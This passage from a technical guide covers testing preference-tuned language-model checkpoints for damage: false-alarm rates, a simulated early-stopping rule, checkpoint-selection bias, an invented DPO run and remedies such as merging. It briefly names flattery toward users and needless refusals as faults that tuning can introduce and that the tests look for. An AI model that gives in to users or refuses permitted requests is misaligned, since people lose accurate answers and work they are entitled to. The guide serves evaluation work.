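Short runs were more useful. After about 30% of training, the ranking of the settings by benchmark scores already correlated with the final ranking at between 0.63 and 0.90, depending on model size. For the 4-billion-parameter model, choosing at that point found the best settings, whereas copying those that had worked best on the 1.7-billion-parameter model gave the worst result among the nine compared. A team can therefore start several runs, drop the weakest early and spend the savings on testing. (Each setting had only one training run, so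 some of the differences may be chance.)

### What to run on each candidate

The costs below are rough estimates for a model of about 8 billion parameters. The first three checks are cheap enough to run on every checkpoint. The next four suit the two or three best checkpoints, and human comparison is for the final one.

| Check | Rough cost | What it catches | What can look like damage |
|---|---|---|---|
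| Rewards, margin and entropy in the log | Minutes of reading | Faulty set-up, instability, a run that isn't learning | A change of β, loss or answer length |
| Probability of held-out preferred answers and their rephrasings | Minutes on one GPU, plus a few hours of writing | Probability moving to worse answers | Probability moving to equally good wordings |
| Perplexity and KL divergence by kind of text | Under one GPU-hour | Large changes on topics the data never covered | A shift toward chat style |
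| Ability tests on paired questions | A few GPU-hours, plus reading the lost answers | Lost or suppressed abilities | Strict marking, a different chat template, lucky guesses |
| Sixteen answers to each of several hundred requests | About one GPU-hour | Answers that have become near-copies | Removal of wrong answers |
| Flattery, calibration and refusal tests | A few GPU-hours | Giving in to users, overconfidence, unsafe or needless refusals | Better acceptance of valid corrections, misread requests |
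| Win rate from a model judge | About one GPU-hour, or the judge's fees | Over-optimization | The judge's bias about length or order |
| Blind human comparison of 400 pairs | About 20 hours of people's time | Answers that people don't prefer | Inconsistent raters |

Both models have to be tested with the same script. Verma once measured a 16.7-point gain from training when the model always wrote its most likely next token, and a 23.6-point loss when it reasoned before answering. Verma also got scores of 30.8% and 23.1% for the same checkpoint, both from tests with 500 questions per dataset, and hasn't been able to reconcile them.

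Mahadik and colleagues found that the settings that scored best on one chat test mostly scored best on the others, but there was almost no such agreement among tests of separate abilities. It therefore makes sense to choose settings by their combined results on several chat tests and to check each ability separately.

### How many alarms are false

Suppose a team runs ten checks, and each raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy models. If the checks are independent, the chance that a healthy model sets off at least one of them is

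$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

Four in ten healthy runs would fail at least one check. Real checks overlap, which usually lowers this figure, but a team that rejects a model after any single alarm will still discard many good ones.

Making every check stricter reduces false alarms but misses more damaged models. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5% each, ten checks would flag only 5% of healthy models, but a check that caught 80% of damaged models at the old threshold would catch only about half of them at the new one. Repeating a check on fresh questions after it raises an alarm works better. If a model fails a check only when both rounds raise an alarm, about 2.5% of healthy models fail at least one of the ten checks, and each check still catches 64% of models with the damage it tests for.

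The reliability of an alarm also depends on how common damage is. In a set of 1,000 runs, for example, 10% might be damaged, and a single check might catch 80% of the damaged runs and falsely flag 5% of the healthy ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Healthy | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Of the 125 alarms, 80 (64%) are real. A pass is more reliable, since only 20 of the 875 runs without an alarm (about 2%) are damaged. If only 2% of all runs were damaged, 25% of the same check's alarms would be real.

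The two problems compound. Suppose all ten checks run on those 1,000 models, and each damaged model has a fault that only one check is designed to find. About 87 damaged models and 361 healthy ones would then set off at least one alarm, so only about a fifth of the flagged models would be damaged. An alarm is therefore a reason to run a more specific test before concluding that the model is damaged.

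These calculations are for testing whether one particular model is damaged. Showing that a training recipe causes damage on average takes many training runs. When scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, Verma calculates that reliably detecting a 5-point difference between recipes takes 16 runs of each, and detecting a 2-point difference takes 99 of each. Few small teams can pay for that many runs, but they can usually test the model they plan to ship on enough questions.

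### EvalStop and the two-decline rule

Over-optimization makes a model worse late in training, so an automatic rule might stop the run when quality falls. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposed stopping after two consecutive declines in the score on a held-out test and keeping the best checkpoint. The paper compared this rule with stopping when the training loss levels off and with stopping every RLHF run at a fixed point.

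In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were right, recall is the share of damaged runs that the rule caught, and the false-positive rate is the share of undamaged runs that it stopped.

| Stopping rule | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two declines in a row on a held-out test | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss has levelled off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
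| Fixed point for every RLHF run | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

Zhang and colleagues trained no language models for these runs. They simulated them all with a program that drew the curves. In damaged runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In healthy runs it kept rising, apart from noise. The program made the loss level off at about the same time in both, so a rule based on loss had little chance of telling them apart. The researchers say the main validation still missing is a test on real training records.

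The false-positive rates also need a correction. A rule that stops every RLHF run should have a false-positive rate of 100%, because it stops all the healthy ones, but its listed rate is 64.5%. The figures would make sense if the total also included the simulated jobs that weren't RLHF, which that rule never stopped. Among healthy RLHF runs alone, the two-decline rule's rate would be about 2.3%.

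Noisy test scores and a lower rate of damage both make the rule even less reliable. When the random error in each score had a standard deviation of 5 points on a 100-point scale, precision was still 91.3% and recall 88.9%. But more than half of the simulated RLHF runs were damaged. If only 10% were, about 46% of the rule's alarms would be correct, after the same correction to the false-positive rate.

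Real healthy runs also often stop improving, which the simulated ones never did. If a model's quality is constant and each test has independent random error, any three consecutive scores have a one in six chance of showing two declines in a row. This will happen at least once in six tests about half the time, and in twenty tests almost always. Testing more often helped in the simulation, but in a run that has levelled off it would mainly add false alarms.

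The rule is still a sensible trigger for further testing. After two declines, a team can test the latest checkpoint and the best one on several hundred fresh questions and stop the run if the drop is larger than chance would explain.

### Why choosing by a test uses it up

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score favors checkpoints that were lucky. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will, on average, be about 3 points above the true level, so a team that reports it as evidence of quality will tend to overstate how good the checkpoint is. Checkpoints that answer the same questions tend to share some of their errors, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

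Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much choosing a checkpoint by its test score inflates that score. In each of 75 training runs, they split the test questions in half and picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half. That checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 points on the half used to pick it, but by only 0.05 points on the other half. Their runs used supervised fine-tuning, but the reasoning applies equally to win rates, refusal tests and any other score that a team uses to choose a checkpoint.

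Small tests make the checks less reliable. One of Verma's checkpoints scored 66.7% on a trivia test of about 36 questions but 55.6% on a test of 500.

The remedy is to run the final evaluation on questions that weren't used to choose the checkpoint. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) used 150 examples to select checkpoints and kept 945 for the final evaluation. That split also suits a small team, because supporting a claim about the model takes more examples than ranking checkpoints.

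Reserving whole benchmarks catches a broader kind of overfitting, because a team's decisions over months can favor the tests it looks at. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes holding out four benchmarks while developing its pretrained model. *Tulu 3* (2024) also used a set of unseen tests, and reports that most development choices held up on them but that the process had overfitted to some extent to the MATH problems.

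A reserved test works only once. If the chosen model fails and the team tries another checkpoint on the same questions, those questions have helped select the model, so the team needs new ones to test the second checkpoint.

### An invented run, from log to decision

In this invented example, a team tunes an 8-billion-parameter model to answer customers' questions about home appliances. As a narrow second task, the model reads the purchase date on a receipt and writes it with the year first, so that another program can use it. The team trains with DPO at β = 0.1 for 1,000 steps, and the preferred answers average 150 tokens. Before training, the team decides to accept a loss of at most 3 points on the receipt task.

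| Measurement | Start | Step 400 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward margin on held-out pairs | 0 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Log-probability per token of preferred answers | −1.10 | −1.14 | −1.32 |
| Perplexity on ordinary text | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| Accuracy on 400 receipts | 92% | 91% | 81% |
| Win rate against the starting model, 500 requests | | 57% | 61% |

The margin has risen steadily, but by step 1,000 the preferred answers have lost 0.22 of log-probability per token, or 33 per answer. Their implicit reward is −3.3, and the margin is positive only because the rejected answers' reward has fallen further, to −6.5. To find out where the probability went, the team scores both rephrasings of the preferred answers and answers that give the opposite advice. The rephrasings have become more likely and the opposite answers less likely, so the displacement looks harmless for customers' questions.

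Perplexity is flat, but 31 of the 50 tokens that lost the most log-probability are digits or hyphens in dates written with the year first, which points to the receipt task.

On that task the model has lost 52 answers and gained 8, a drop of 11 points. Some of this could come from the marking, so the team reads all 52. In 30 the date is right but written another way, such as "3 May 2026". In the other 22 it is wrong, often because the model swapped the day and the month. If the team counts only the content, the drop is 3.5 points (90% interval −5.7 to −1.3), so the model fails the limit either way. Adding two solved examples to the prompt brings accuracy back to 90%, which suggests that tuning suppressed most of the ability without erasing it.

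Last, the team checks whether the higher win rate makes up for this. The answers have grown longer, so the team repeats the comparison with answers matched for length. The win rate is then 56% at step 400 and 52% at step 1,000. The difference could be chance, but the team no longer has evidence that the last 600 steps improved the answers, and it does have evidence that they damaged the receipt task.

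The team therefore picks step 400 and opens the reserved set. On 600 new receipts, this checkpoint loses 15 correct answers and gains 9, a drop of 1 point with a 90% interval from −2.3 to +0.3, which is within the limit. In 400 blind comparisons, people prefer its answers 226 times, or 56.5%, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 61%. The flattery and refusal tests show no change beyond their limits, and the people who tried the model by hand raised no doubts like those OpenAI overrode before the GPT-4o withdrawal, so the team ships step 400.

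### Choosing a remedy

**An earlier checkpoint** is the simplest remedy when damage appears late, as in the invented run. Real runs can deteriorate far more than that one. *GroupDPO* (2026) reports on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained with a DPO variant that learns from groups of answers. The model solved 74.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems at step 200 and none at step 1,139. Tang's overfitted run used the same β and learning rate as the successful one but lasted 150 steps instead of 100.

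A team that saves its checkpoints during training can measure their win rates afterwards. This weakens the argument in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) that stopping early is not an option because nobody can monitor the win rate during training. The paper's other reason, that choosing by the loss on unseen pairs gives a worse checkpoint, is well supported.

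Going back to an earlier checkpoint is less useful when the checkpoints differ only slightly. Chang and colleagues also chose checkpoints by accuracy on about 300 separate questions, which was only 0.01 points better than always keeping the last checkpoint, with an interval from −0.33 to +0.35. A team should therefore have a specific loss in mind before it gives up later training.

**Changing the data or the loss** makes more sense when the damage is present from the first checkpoints or follows a pattern in the pairs. If every preferred answer is long prose, the team can add pairs in which a short label or a fixed format wins. If the opposite answers gained probability, the team can filter out the pairs most likely to cause displacement. In *GroupDPO*, adding the likelihood term at the same β prevented the collapse, and the model still solved 85.8% of the problems at step 1,139.

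Hugging Face's library includes loss functions designed for several faults, including swapped labels and length bias. One of them, APO, has two versions. The first raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones, and the library's guide suggests it when the model's own answers are worse than the preferred ones. The second is for a model whose answers are already better than the preferred ones. It lowers the probability of both, so a fall for the preferred answers is intended and should not count as a warning sign. Lowering the learning rate is often worth trying before any of these losses, because it changes nothing else.

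**Merging with the starting model** suits moderate losses spread over many abilities, when earlier checkpoints haven't yet learned the preferences. If α is the tuned model's share, the merged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{tuned}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{start}}$$

The mixture can also include earlier versions of the model. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes a model adapted to Wolof, a West African language, and then tuned with DPO on mostly English pairs. To limit forgetting, its developers combined equal parts of the original model, the supervised version and the DPO version, which worked best of the mixtures they tried.

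*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that merging an instruction-tuned model with its pretrained version consistently produced some mixtures that were more accurate than either model and better calibrated than the tuned one. Merging also repaired SmolLM3, but it was unreliable in other studies, so any merge is an experiment that may fail. Trying five values of the mixing weight α also means choosing among five new models, and the chosen one needs testing on data that wasn't used to choose it.

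**Stopping** is the right decision when repeated changes don't bring the losses within the limits, or when the gain in win rate is too small to justify the losses. The team then ships the starting model, which it already knows well. Setting the number of attempts in advance helps, because every damaged model has some chance of passing the checks. If that chance is 20% and the team tests five damaged models, the chance that at least one passes is about two in three.
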